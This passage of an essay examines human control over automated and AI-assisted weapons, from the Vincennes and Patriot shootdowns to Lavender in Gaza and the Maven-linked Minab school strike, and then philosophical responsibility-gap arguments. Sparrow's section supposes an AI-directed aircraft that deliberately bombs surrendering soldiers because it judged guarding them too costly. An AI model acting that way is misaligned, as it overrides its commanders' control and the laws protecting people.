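Douer and Meyer treat a person's abilities and values as fixed, but Schwarz argues that the system changes them. In her account, operators and software form a single system that influences how the operators think, and she rejects the view that technology is a neutral tool whose user remains in charge. The software can take into account only what someone has turned into data, and operators see what it selects, at the pace it sets. Speed also favours action over reflection.

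Schwarz, drawing on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, says that people can take moral responsibility for a decision only if they see themselves as moral agents, have adequate knowledge and reach the decision through their own reasoning. Fast recommendations from an opaque system undermine the last two conditions. She also fears that soldiers who leave hard decisions to software will gradually lose the ability to make them. The Australian Army Research Centre attributes this worry about "moral deskilling" to the philosopher Shannon Vallor. If Schwarz is right, being in charge of such a system weakens the judgement a person needs to check it.

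Schwarz concedes that training and long experience with a particular system might overcome some of these cognitive limits. But developers update the software so often that operators may never form a stable understanding of how it behaves. She still considers meaningful human control a useful legal concept because it can secure a minimum of human involvement, but she doubts whether that involvement can amount to moral control.

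One reply is that armed forces have always shaped soldiers' judgement, using drill, checklists and rules of engagement to influence what soldiers notice and how they respond. For example, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe how Australia expanded ethics training after an inquiry found credible evidence that its special forces had unlawfully killed 39 civilians or prisoners in Afghanistan. The killings are also a reminder that judgement can fail badly even when no software is involved. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* similarly presents AI as continuing a long process of moving sensing and judgement into weapons. Ideally, this would leave people more time for larger questions, such as whether an attack is lawful.

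Influence alone is not a good objection to these systems, since training and procedures also influence soldiers and nobody wants soldiers without them. Schwarz's argument is stronger against influence that soldiers cannot examine. A lawyer can read a written procedure and challenge it. Schwarz points out that an operator also usually knows something about a commander's background and biases, which helps in deciding when to question an order. An operator has much less information for judging a recommendation from an opaque system. Armed forces could narrow this difference by showing operators the sources behind each recommendation and updating the software less often, although fewer updates would leave known faults in place for longer.

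The experiments do not support her claim that outcomes are "invariably skewed in favour of machine decisions". The Israeli personnel trusted human intelligence officers more than software, and the cadets kept most of their first answers. Her prediction about the gradual loss of moral skill is harder to assess. Some support comes from the people who kept making an AI system's errors after losing access to it, but they were classifying images, not deciding whether to kill. A proper test would follow the same operators for months or years and compare the decisions they make without the software at the beginning and at the end.

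## What have air defences and recent wars shown about operators' control?

Armed forces have used automated weapons for decades, so the wartime record covers conditions missing from short experiments, such as prolonged use, fear and pressure for quick approval. But investigators study disasters more closely than successes, and governments choose what to release. The record can therefore show how control failed in particular cases, but it gives almost no basis for estimating how often control fails.

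### The Vincennes, 1988

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both civilian and military aircraft. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the plane by radar and picked up its transponder code. The crew, in a windowless control room, saw a symbol with a track number and had to call up a separate readout to learn the plane's altitude. Seven minutes after take-off, the ship fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on the airliner. The captain had less than four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

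The Navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared Aegis's recordings with the crew's memories. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian code, but crew members remembered it descending towards them, and one had reported a military code associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. Fogarty concluded that the equipment had worked and that people under stress had probably distorted the data to fit the attack they expected. He also recommended changes to the displays, because the large screens did not show altitude.

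Later analysts have put more of the blame on the interface. The system had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to an American aircraft that was descending far away, so anyone who typed in the old number would have seen a falling altitude. Nobody has proved that this caused the mistake. Kahn and colleagues treat the Vincennes as a case of people rejecting a machine's correct identification, but if the track numbers misled the crew, they believed the machine while reading data about the wrong plane.

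### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its software classifies radar tracks by features such as speed, height and flight path, and shows the crew a symbol for each track. In automatic mode, it fires at whatever it has classified as an incoming missile unless someone stops it.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to base, killing its crew, Kevin Main and David Williams. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the screen showed it heading for the battery. The soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, received no reply, and fired.

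According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the criteria for that class of missile were too broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's crew had trained on generic threats and had little practice at recognising false alarms. They also lacked the communications that would have given them a wider picture of air traffic.

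On April 2 a Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. This time the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). Soldiers had been keeping their launchers on standby as a safeguard. When the false missile appeared, an officer ordered them to make the launchers ready, apparently expecting to give a separate order to fire. But the system was in automatic mode, and it fired without a further order once the launchers were ready.

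The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot crews had learned to trust the software. Crews had trained mainly to defeat missiles, but the board pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi missiles. If the software had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones.

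Automation also had benefits here, since the nine missiles might have killed many people and left little time for discussion. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, argued that supervising an automated system takes more expertise than operating a manual one, and that the Army had trained its crews as if it took less. He did not conclude that the Army should abandon automation.

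### Bode and Watts on air defence operators

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts looked for a pattern in such cases in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021). They set three conditions for meaningful control over a particular attack: operators must understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, understand the situation around them, and be able to scrutinise the system's output instead of simply trusting it. Bode and Watts found that existing air defence systems already compromise all three, even with a person in or on the loop.

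Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, explains how automation has changed the operator's role in air defence. Designers have been automating these systems since the 1960s because they thought people were too slow to stop low-flying anti-ship missiles. Operators became supervisors who have little to do for long periods and then must act within seconds. The more tasks the machine takes over, the harder it is for operators to follow what it is doing. On the French Crotale system, for example, detection and tracking are automatic, and the operator has limited time to override the software's choice of sensor.

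Besides the Vincennes and the two Patriot cases, Bode and Watts examined the shootdowns of Malaysia Airlines flight 17, which a Russian-made Buk missile destroyed over Ukraine in 2014, and Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, which an Iranian unit shot down near Tehran in 2020. Iran's investigators said the soldiers had moved their launcher without realigning it, so an airliner climbing away from the airport seemed to be approaching from another direction. The operator could not reach his command centre and fired without permission. Canada, which lost many citizens and residents, complained that Iran had offered little evidence for this account.

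These disasters strongly support the claim that operators often lack situational awareness, but they are weaker evidence that automation is the cause. The Tehran operator, by Iran's account, had a badly aligned launcher and no working link to his superiors, and more automatic sharing of air traffic data might have saved the plane. A study of failures also can't show how often operators noticed a false alarm and held their fire. Still, the finding undermines the common assurance that a weapon is under control because someone is watching it.

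Bode also concludes that by accepting a reduced human role in air defences, which at least 89 countries operate, governments have set an unwritten standard for how little human control is enough. One could object that countries accepted this role for a narrow purpose, mostly shooting at missiles, and not for attacks on people. But similar technology has spread beyond air defence, which weakens this objection.

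### Libya and the Kargu-2

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish attack drone that can circle before diving on a target. In March 2020, forces allied with the Libyan government used drones against the retreating troops of the rival commander Khalifa Haftar. A UN panel of experts on Libya reported in 2021 that drones had hunted down these troops. It listed the Kargu-2 as an example of a lethal autonomous weapon and wrote that such weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to the operator. Newspapers reported that, for the first time, a drone might have killed people without orders.

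The panel did not establish that. A drone that can attack without a link to its operator may also fly with one, and the panel did not say which mode the Kargu-2 was in during the attacks. It also did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2 operating autonomously, or describe what the operators could see or how long they had to intervene.

The manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator carries out every mission in full. But Bode found that before the UN report STM had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes", along with image processing and deep learning. The company had reasons to stress autonomy when selling the drone and human control when defending it. Without the drone's logs, outsiders cannot tell from wreckage and brochures whether the operators in Libya were in control, so the case is poor evidence for a historic first.

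### Ukraine after the link fails

Most machine vision in Ukraine only locks on to a target that the operator has already picked. The software searches each new video frame for the closest match and steers towards it. Operators want this because jamming, hills and buildings often cut the radio link when a drone is near the ground. In a study of Ukraine's autonomous warfare for the think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar (2025) reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%.

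Once the link fails, the operator sees static or the last frame received and cannot call off the attack. If the link fails 500 metres from the target and the drone flies at 25 metres a second, the operator's last view is 20 seconds old on impact. In that time, a soldier could raise his hands, or smoke could hide a vehicle so that the software follows a similar shape nearby. The attack is still based on a person's judgement about a particular target they have seen.

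A drone that flies 30 kilometres to its search area at the same speed, with no link, strikes at least 20 minutes after anyone could last intervene. The operator has judged a place and a kind of object without seeing the target. Ukraine's military intelligence service said in 2025 that Russia's V2U drone could search for and select targets this way, using an Nvidia minicomputer. The Molniya that hit Zaporizhzhia is the best-documented case so far, although the evidence for its autonomy comes from one side in the war.

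Ukrainian companies are moving in the same direction. Matviyuk, a drone developer, told Air Force Times his firm supports "using the human element less and less" in the operator's job. Autonomy lets one person manage more drones, which matters to a country short of soldiers, and keeps the drones flying through jamming. Neither army publishes figures on how often a drone hits something other than what its operator selected. Videos of successful strikes are plentiful, but armies have little reason to release videos of failed ones, so the hit rate Bondar reported is weak evidence of the danger to civilians.

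### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

People approved the strikes that Israel's targeting software helped to plan in Gaza, but what they checked beforehand is disputed. One program, Gospel, proposes buildings and other sites. Another, Lavender, gave individual Palestinians a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants, according to the Israeli magazine +972. In April 2024 the magazine published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand experience of the software.

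The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. Early in the war, the army checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and found the software right about 90% of the time. The army then let officers adopt the list without examining the data behind each name. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except a stamp of approval. Officers mainly checked whether the person was a man, since the army assumed that any woman on the list was there by mistake.

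At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or just over five working weeks. If the 90% figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it were not militants by the army's own standard. The officers said the software sometimes flagged police, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a militant's name and nickname. Checking whether a target was a woman would catch few of these errors.

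The officers' information also went out of date between the alert and the strike. They said another program alerted them when a marked man entered his home, but the bombing might follow hours later. Sometimes he had left by then, and the bomb killed his family but not him. The officers could have checked again before the strike, but said they often didn't, particularly when the target was a junior militant.

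The Israeli military rejected much of this. It told The Guardian that Lavender was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently, and it denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. The two accounts of the checks could both be true, because officers under pressure may not perform the checks that written rules require. But the accounts contradict each other on whether the software made predictions about people.

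Six officers described similar procedures, which is significant evidence, especially as several admitted to conduct that reflects badly on themselves. But the officers are anonymous, and their accounts cannot establish how common 20-second reviews were across the army or throughout the war. Records of who opened which file, and for how long, could settle much of this, but Israel has not published any. The officers' accounts also differ from the experiment in *Black Box Warfare*, in which Israeli personnel were warier of software than of human analysts. One explanation is that the participants in the experiment had no quota of targets to meet.

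### Maven and the school in Minab

The best evidence about a single decision comes from the 2026 war on Iran. The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said that Maven also identified which unit was best placed to hit a target and suggested routes and munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Defense One reported that Anthropic's chatbot Claude was one component of the system. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). This average does not measure how long anyone spent on each target, because many people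 worked in parallel and had prepared part of the list earlier.

One of those targets, on the morning of February 28, was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The local prosecutor's final count was 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Iranian state media had earlier reported at least 175 dead. The evidence strongly suggests that the United States hit the school, though Donald Trump initially blamed Iran. Just Security notes that video shows a Tomahawk missile hitting the neighbouring naval base that day, that experts found fragments consistent with Tomahawks, and that no other country in the war is known to use them. Crust News says two missiles hit the school, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) still listed the number as unknown in July.

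The school stood on land that had belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images from 2013 showed a single compound, but by 2016 a fence and a new entrance separated the school from the base, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. A playground and sports markings also appeared. An American intelligence database still listed the site as military. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, cites a Bloomberg investigation that found some analysts had noticed the changes, but nobody had entered them in the main targeting database. The Decoder reports that one analyst's note from 2019 never reached the targeting staff because it was in a system not connected to theirs.

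People had several chances to catch the error. Human reviewers would have checked the targets 24 to 48 hours before the attack, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. If something had seemed odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone did. A reviewer who saw only the current image and a record describing a military site had little reason to ask.

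Some commanders apparently had better information than that. CNN's sources, cited in Consortium News' *US Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings' on School Massacre* (2026), say analysts warned that some target records were out of date, but senior commanders went ahead for "expediency", to avoid delaying the target lists. If this is right, the commanders knew the records might be wrong, unlike the operator in the classic case, who trusts a machine because it gives no sign of trouble.

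Accounts of AI's role in the strike have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the strike probably reflected ordinary human error, according to the version in Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. By September, officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation were also blaming heavy reliance on AI, compressed timelines and, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), cuts to the staff who worked on preventing civilian harm. These explanations are compatible, since an outdated record could have put the school on the list and reliance on software could have made people less likely to check it.

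Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That may be true in the sense that Maven displayed exactly what the database contained, but it leaves open whether a targeting system should warn users that a record is ten years old. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that companies do not build such features because armed forces rarely ask for them. The Decoder mentions one inexpensive option, an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps.

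The Pentagon had not published its findings by November 26, 2026, nearly nine months after the strike, although the investigators had reportedly submitted a report in April. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reported in July that officials had completed two stages of the usual damage assessment within a week, but commanders had not ordered the third, which would help explain the intelligence failure. Bloomberg reported in October that the Pentagon would withhold the findings until after the midterm elections on November 3. A UN fact-finding mission had concluded that the school was "clearly identifiable", a finding the State Department dismissed. Everything known about Maven's contribution therefore comes from unnamed officials, none of whom has released the logs that would show what the reviewers saw.

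### Failures of data, software, interface and procedure

Control can fail because the information is wrong, the software processes it badly, the screen or radio link does not give operators what they need, or an organisation's rules and habits prevent them from using it. Most of these cases involved more than one failure. The table follows the best-supported accounts, and its entries for Lavender rely on +972's sources.

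| Case | Data | Software | Interface | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Mostly correct | Worked as designed | Altitude hard to read; track number reused | Crew did not cross-check reports under fire |
| Patriot and Tornado | No reply from the aircraft | Missile category too broad | Symbol instead of an aircraft; poor links to headquarters | Little training on false alarms |
| Patriot and F/A-18 | False radar track | Reported a missile | Effect of "ready" apparently unclear to the crew | Launchers made ready in automatic mode |
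| Molniya | Unknown | Failed to avoid a building | No link after launch | Experimental drone sent into a city |
| Lavender | Ambiguous signs of membership | About 10% of flags wrong | Unknown | Reviews of about 20 seconds |
| Minab | Record about ten years old | No fault established | Warning stored in a separate system | Commanders bypassed warnings |

Of these failures, outdated data has the least to do with automation. In May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms agency. The CIA's director told Congress that the databases used to check the target still listed the embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer had doubts about the target beforehand but failed to stop the strike. The Belgrade strike is close to what reportedly happened in Minab 27 years later, but it happened without Maven.

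Automation can still multiply the damage that a bad database does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of the entries on a target list are out of date. If reviewers examine 100 targets and catch 90% of the errors, they will approve 0.1 wrong strikes on average. If software lets the same people process 1,000 targets, but they catch only half of the errors because they are rushed, they will approve five on average. That is fifty times as many wrong strikes with the same database. The longer list accounts for a tenfold increase, and the weaker checks multiply that by five. More staff, or software that looks for outdated records, could reverse the weakening of the checks. In the Iran war, the Pentagon reportedly increased the pace while cutting some of the staff whose job was to prevent civilian harm.

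Autonomy in the strict sense reduced human control most in the F/A-18 case, where an automatic mode turned a preparatory step into a launch, and in the Molniya case, where nobody could act on new information after take-off. In the Vincennes case, by contrast, more automation might have helped. The crew's account of the aircraft was less accurate than the machine's recordings, and a system that had alerted them to the civilian code and the rising altitude might have prevented the attack.

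How useful more time would have been depended on what people could have done with it. The Patriot crew might not have learned much about the Tornado in another minute, unless they had used it to reach headquarters. Satellite images showing a playground at the Minab target had existed for years, and someone with an hour to compare them could have taken the school off the list without a new sensor or an explanation of an algorithm.

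## Is anyone morally responsible for a death that nobody could foresee?

Before the strike on the school in Minab, some American analysts had reportedly noticed that the site had changed, and others could have found out from satellite images. Someone may be to blame for those deaths, though the Pentagon has not said who. Blame is harder to assign when an autonomous weapon kills someone through a fault or coincidence that nobody could have discovered in time. A responsibility gap exists if someone ought to answer for such a death but no person meets the conditions of responsibility.

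### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility. People must have control over what they do, so that they could have chosen differently, and they must know enough about what they are doing. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) expresses the second condition in terms of foresight, saying that people are not responsible for an outcome they could not have foreseen. But ignorance is not always an excuse. A doctor who prescribes penicillin without asking about allergies is responsible for an allergic reaction, because a careful doctor would have asked.

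"Responsible" also has more than one meaning. Calling people responsible can mean that they should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs when asked, or that others may rightly blame, resent or praise them. A commander may owe a family an explanation for a strike without deserving blame for it.

Opacity mainly threatens the knowledge condition. A commander freely decides to launch a munition guided by a neural network, but may not know that the network misclassifies some civilian transmitter as a military radar. This ignorance also weakens the commander's control, since people can't act to avoid an effect they don't expect.

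*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) plays down the problem of opacity. It argues that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, and that software can record what information a commander considered and which options they rejected. Such records would help investigators in a case like Minab, but if the commander had no way of knowing about the danger, the records would support that excuse. The article treats unpredictable behaviour as a more serious ethical problem than opacity.

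### Matthias on machines that learn

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. He begins with how people already divide responsibility for machines. A manual tells the operator what a machine will do, and an operator who uses it accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias then argues as follows:

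1. People are responsible for a machine's action only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict it.
2. A machine that learns during use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict each action.
3. Neither of them is therefore responsible for the actions they could not predict.
4. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
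5. Society therefore faces a growing number of harms for which nobody is responsible.

To support the second premise, Matthias describes how programmers have gradually lost control. Programmers of conventional software write every line and can find the faulty one, but a neural network has no such lines to inspect, so its developers can only test it. Some systems also keep learning by trial and error while they work, which makes some errors unavoidable. In one of his examples, a lift system that adapts to traffic in an office tower makes an executive on the 34th floor wait half an hour and miss an important meeting, which the manufacturer could not have predicted.

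The manufacturer could still have known how often the lifts would perform badly. Matthias does not think this is enough to make it responsible, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not rule out an error. This standard is too strict for weapons. Artillery crews know only roughly where their shells will land, but they are still responsible if they fire near a village. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without a proper warning. People can therefore be responsible for putting a risky machine into use even if they cannot predict what it will do on a particular day.

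His argument is strongest for a weapon that keeps learning after launch, because its test results no longer describe it. It is weaker for a weapon with fixed software and a well-measured failure rate, as long as it is used in conditions like those of the test.

### Sparrow on who could answer for a robot's war crime

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, a philosophy paper that shares its title with Article 36's later one, asks who would be responsible for a robot's war crime. He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not malfunctioned or misidentified them. It may have calculated, for instance, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow's argument has five steps:

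1. It is wrong to use a weapon if its nature makes it typically impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does.
3. Neither is the commander who sends it into battle.
4. Neither is the machine.
5. Nobody else could be responsible, so it is wrong to use such a weapon.

Sparrow bases the first step on respect for the enemy. He argues that killing people without anyone being answerable treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. There is also a practical reason, which is that nobody can prosecute a war crime without identifying a culprit. He accepts that war involves accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that would make such deaths routine.

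The programmers would be responsible if they had been negligent. But if they warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, whoever deploys it takes on the responsibility. A machine that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow thinks that blaming the programmers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.

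Armed forces generally prefer to hold the commander responsible, because he or she accepted the risk by ordering the attack. Sparrow agrees about artillery and weapons that are merely unpredictable. But he argues that if a machine really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders influence its actions without determining them. Beyond some degree of autonomy, it would therefore be unfair to blame the commander for the machine's choices.

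The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that something can be morally responsible only if people can punish it, and that punishment requires it to be able to suffer in a way that others would take seriously. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in The Gradient, calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. If a machine could suffer in this way, its destruction would matter morally as much as a soldier's death, so sending it to war in place of soldiers would defeat the purpose.

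Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions that their officers don't fully control but are too young to be fully responsible for those decisions. An armed force would wrong the dead by blaming nobody, but if it insisted on blaming the commander, it would risk punishing someone unjustly.

Sparrow's argument does not apply to a radar-seeking munition, which follows a rule that people chose. He accepts that the autonomous weapons of his time were comparable to other long-range weapons that can go astray. Writers often cite him together with Matthias, but Matthias argues that a responsibility gap arises because people cannot predict the machine, whereas Sparrow argues that it arises because the machine supposedly makes its own choices. Only Matthias's argument applies directly to opaque weapons that do not choose their own goals.

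### Does the weapon decide anything?

In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, Robillard rejects Sparrow's argument as incoherent. If a weapon makes genuine decisions, it ought to be responsible for them. If it doesn't, its conduct reduces to the decisions of the people who designed and deployed it. Either way, no machine makes a decision to kill for which nobody is responsible.

Child soldiers are a difficulty for this reply, because a ten-year-old makes genuine decisions without being fully responsible for them. It is unclear whether a machine could be in the same position. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) suggest that the dividing line may be whether the machine can choose its own ends. A radar-hunting munition plainly can't, so Robillard's conclusion holds for it, and the rule to strike whatever transmits a certain signal is a human decision.

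Robillard's reply rules out the machine as a decision-maker, but it does not settle whether the people who made the decision knew enough to be responsible for its effects. Suppose the munition strikes a civilian weather radar whose signal resembles a military one, and kills a technician. The radar is a new model that its owners switched on for the first time that morning, and nobody on the attacking side could have known about it. Human decisions led to the strike at every stage, but everyone involved might still be excused by ignorance, which would leave nobody morally responsible for the death.

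### Responsibility for taking a risk

Several philosophers reply that commanders are responsible for the risk they take, even if they do not control which death results. The commander cannot determine which radar the munition will strike, but does decide whether to launch it, and without the launch no one would be in danger. The commander also knows that weapons sometimes fail, so can be asked to justify exposing people to that danger.

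This reply works well for the civilians who might arrive beside a radar during a long search. A commander who knows that someone will probably have arrived after six hours cannot plead ignorance just because nobody knew who it would be. The reply also deals with much of the problem of opacity. A commander who uses software in woodland, knowing that nobody has tested it there, is taking a risk of unknown size, which may be more reckless than taking a known one.

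Blaming the commander is harder to justify in the case of the new weather radar. The commander could foresee that something might go wrong, but only in the way that any driver can foresee an accident. Such general knowledge gives the commander a duty to explain why the attack was worth the risk, and perhaps to apologise, but it is a poor reason for blame if the testing was thorough and the intelligence was recent. Those who think responsibility means having to give an explanation can say that there is no responsibility gap. Those who think it means deserving blame will find nobody responsible, although they may conclude that the death was an accident and that nobody ought to be blamed.

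Luck also creates a difficulty. Suppose two commanders launch identical munitions after identical checks. One munition kills the technician and the other hits an empty military site. If commanders are responsible only for the risk, both are responsible for the same thing, and nobody is responsible for the technician's death. This may be fair to the commanders, but it leaves the family without someone to answer for the death, which Sparrow thinks they are owed.

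### Sharing responsibility

A commander may have taken a reasonable risk because someone else supplied bad information. If the developers knew that the two radar signals resembled each other and left this out of the manual, most of the blame is theirs. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues more generally that the military chain of command solves the problem of who is responsible, because it already distributes responsibility among many people.

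Simpson and Müller use a similar idea against Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers. They think responsibility for the killings committed by children in the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in central Africa, clearly lies with its leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him abduct, arm and command the children. The children's limited competence makes the adults more responsible. Likewise, it is negligent to let a learner drive alone. Simpson and Müller conclude that those who deploy nearly autonomous robots are responsible for the robots' unjust killings.

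The comparison is persuasive when the people in charge know that the machine is not competent to do its task. But nobody would call a driving instructor negligent if a pupil who had passed every test crashed because of an undetectable brake fault. A carefully tested munition that strikes a new weather radar is closer to that case than to Kony's army.

An armed force may know things that no single member knows. In the Minab case, an analyst's note reportedly never reached the targeting staff. Even if no individual was at fault for that, the organisation could still be responsible for keeping its records in separate systems. An armed force can also foresee deaths that no single commander can. Suppose each launch carries a 0.1% chance of killing someone through a fault that nobody can specify beforehand. A commander who launches one munition can reasonably expect no such death. A defence ministry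 that plans 1,000 launches should expect about one, and the chance of at least one is 63%. Officials who approve the weapon knowing these odds accept that somebody will probably die.

Sharing responsibility among several people closes many of the gaps that seem to exist when one looks only at the commander. Some gaps remain because nobody had access to the missing fact, or because each person made a small, reasonable assumption and these together led to a death. In those cases, one can say that the armed force is responsible and should compensate the victims, but this does not make any of its members blameworthy.

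### Are some gaps acceptable?

Simpson and Müller accept that there may be deaths for which nobody is to blame, but deny that this makes a weapon impermissible. They compare weapons with bridges. Engineers build a bridge to withstand particular loads and conditions, which Simpson and Müller call its "tolerance level". If it collapses under conditions it should have withstood, the engineer, the inspector or a user is responsible. But if it collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is, because the money for a stronger bridge was better spent elsewhere.

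Under one proposal, autonomous weapons may be used only if they expose the enemy's civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and only if that risk is as low as is technically feasible. A weapon could meet both conditions and still kill some civilians. If everyone involved had done what was required of them, nobody would be to blame for those deaths.

This is more demanding than asking whether fewer people die overall. To show why, Simpson and Müller imagine 20 million people who each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy would cut expected deaths to 11 by lowering the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million of them, but it would raise the risk to 1 in 100,000 for the other million. It would save 29 lives overall by making those one million people five times as likely to die.

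Another policy would remove the risk for half the population and halve it for the rest, leaving 10 expected deaths. Simpson and Müller reject the policy that puts one million people in greater danger and argue that replacing soldiers with robots can resemble the policy that benefits everyone.

Whether the radar-hunting munition reduces the risk to civilians depends on which civilians one considers. If it replaces artillery fire, people who live near the front may be much safer, while people who work beside civilian radars far behind the front face a new danger. The average risk to civilians could fall even though the radar workers' risk rises, which is the kind of trade that Simpson and Müller reject. Their conditions also require a reliable comparison with human forces, and they admit that it is hard to say whether autonomous weapons or human forces would be more dangerous.

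Their reply refutes the claim that someone must be to blame for every death in war, which would rule out most weapons. They leave the responsibility gap in place and ask people to accept it. Accepting it is more reasonable if the attacker measured the risk beforehand than if the attacker declares afterwards that a death was outside the tolerance level.

### Tracking and tracing

One can try to design weapons so that responsibility gaps do not arise, instead of looking for someone to blame after a death. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for this, adapted from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, on whom Schwarz also draws. Fischer and Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. The paper treats the weapon as part of that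 process.

Their first condition, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the facts changed in a way that mattered morally, the system's behaviour would have to change too. Their example of a failure is software that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

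The radar-hunting munition tracks a commander's reason for destroying radars, but not the reason for holding back when a bus stops beside one, unless it has a sensor that can detect the bus. Better sensors are one remedy, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that designers can also change the surroundings, for instance by giving self-driving cars separate lanes. Similarly, a simple munition might satisfy the tracking condition over a fenced base where no bus can stop.

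"Tracing" requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car at the moment of the crash, but the responsibility traces back to the earlier choice to drink.

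Tracing therefore requires someone to understand, before the launch, both the weapon and their own responsibility for its use. Nobody has to watch the strike or be able to stop it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how a gap can arise when different people hold these two kinds of knowledge. The programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use. The commanders know that they will have to answer for it, but they overestimate the weapon because they have too little training or experience. In the radar example, the engineer may know which civilian signals confuse the sensor, while the commander knows only that he or she is in charge.

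Telling the commander about those signals would close this gap, but a log that investigators read afterwards would not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think users have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check possible. They doubt that commanders can currently carry out this check. Citing the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, they list what a general would have to consider, including whether the weapon can comply with the law in that particular place, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, and whether an enemy could tamper with its software.

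The main criticism concerns whose reasons the system should track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave this open, saying the reasons may be those of users, designers or legislators. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, tries to resolve an ambiguity in the debate about their framework. One of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's own examples shows the difficulty. In it, a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack. They count the weapon as under meaningful human control because it does what the commander wants and the commander is clearly culpable.

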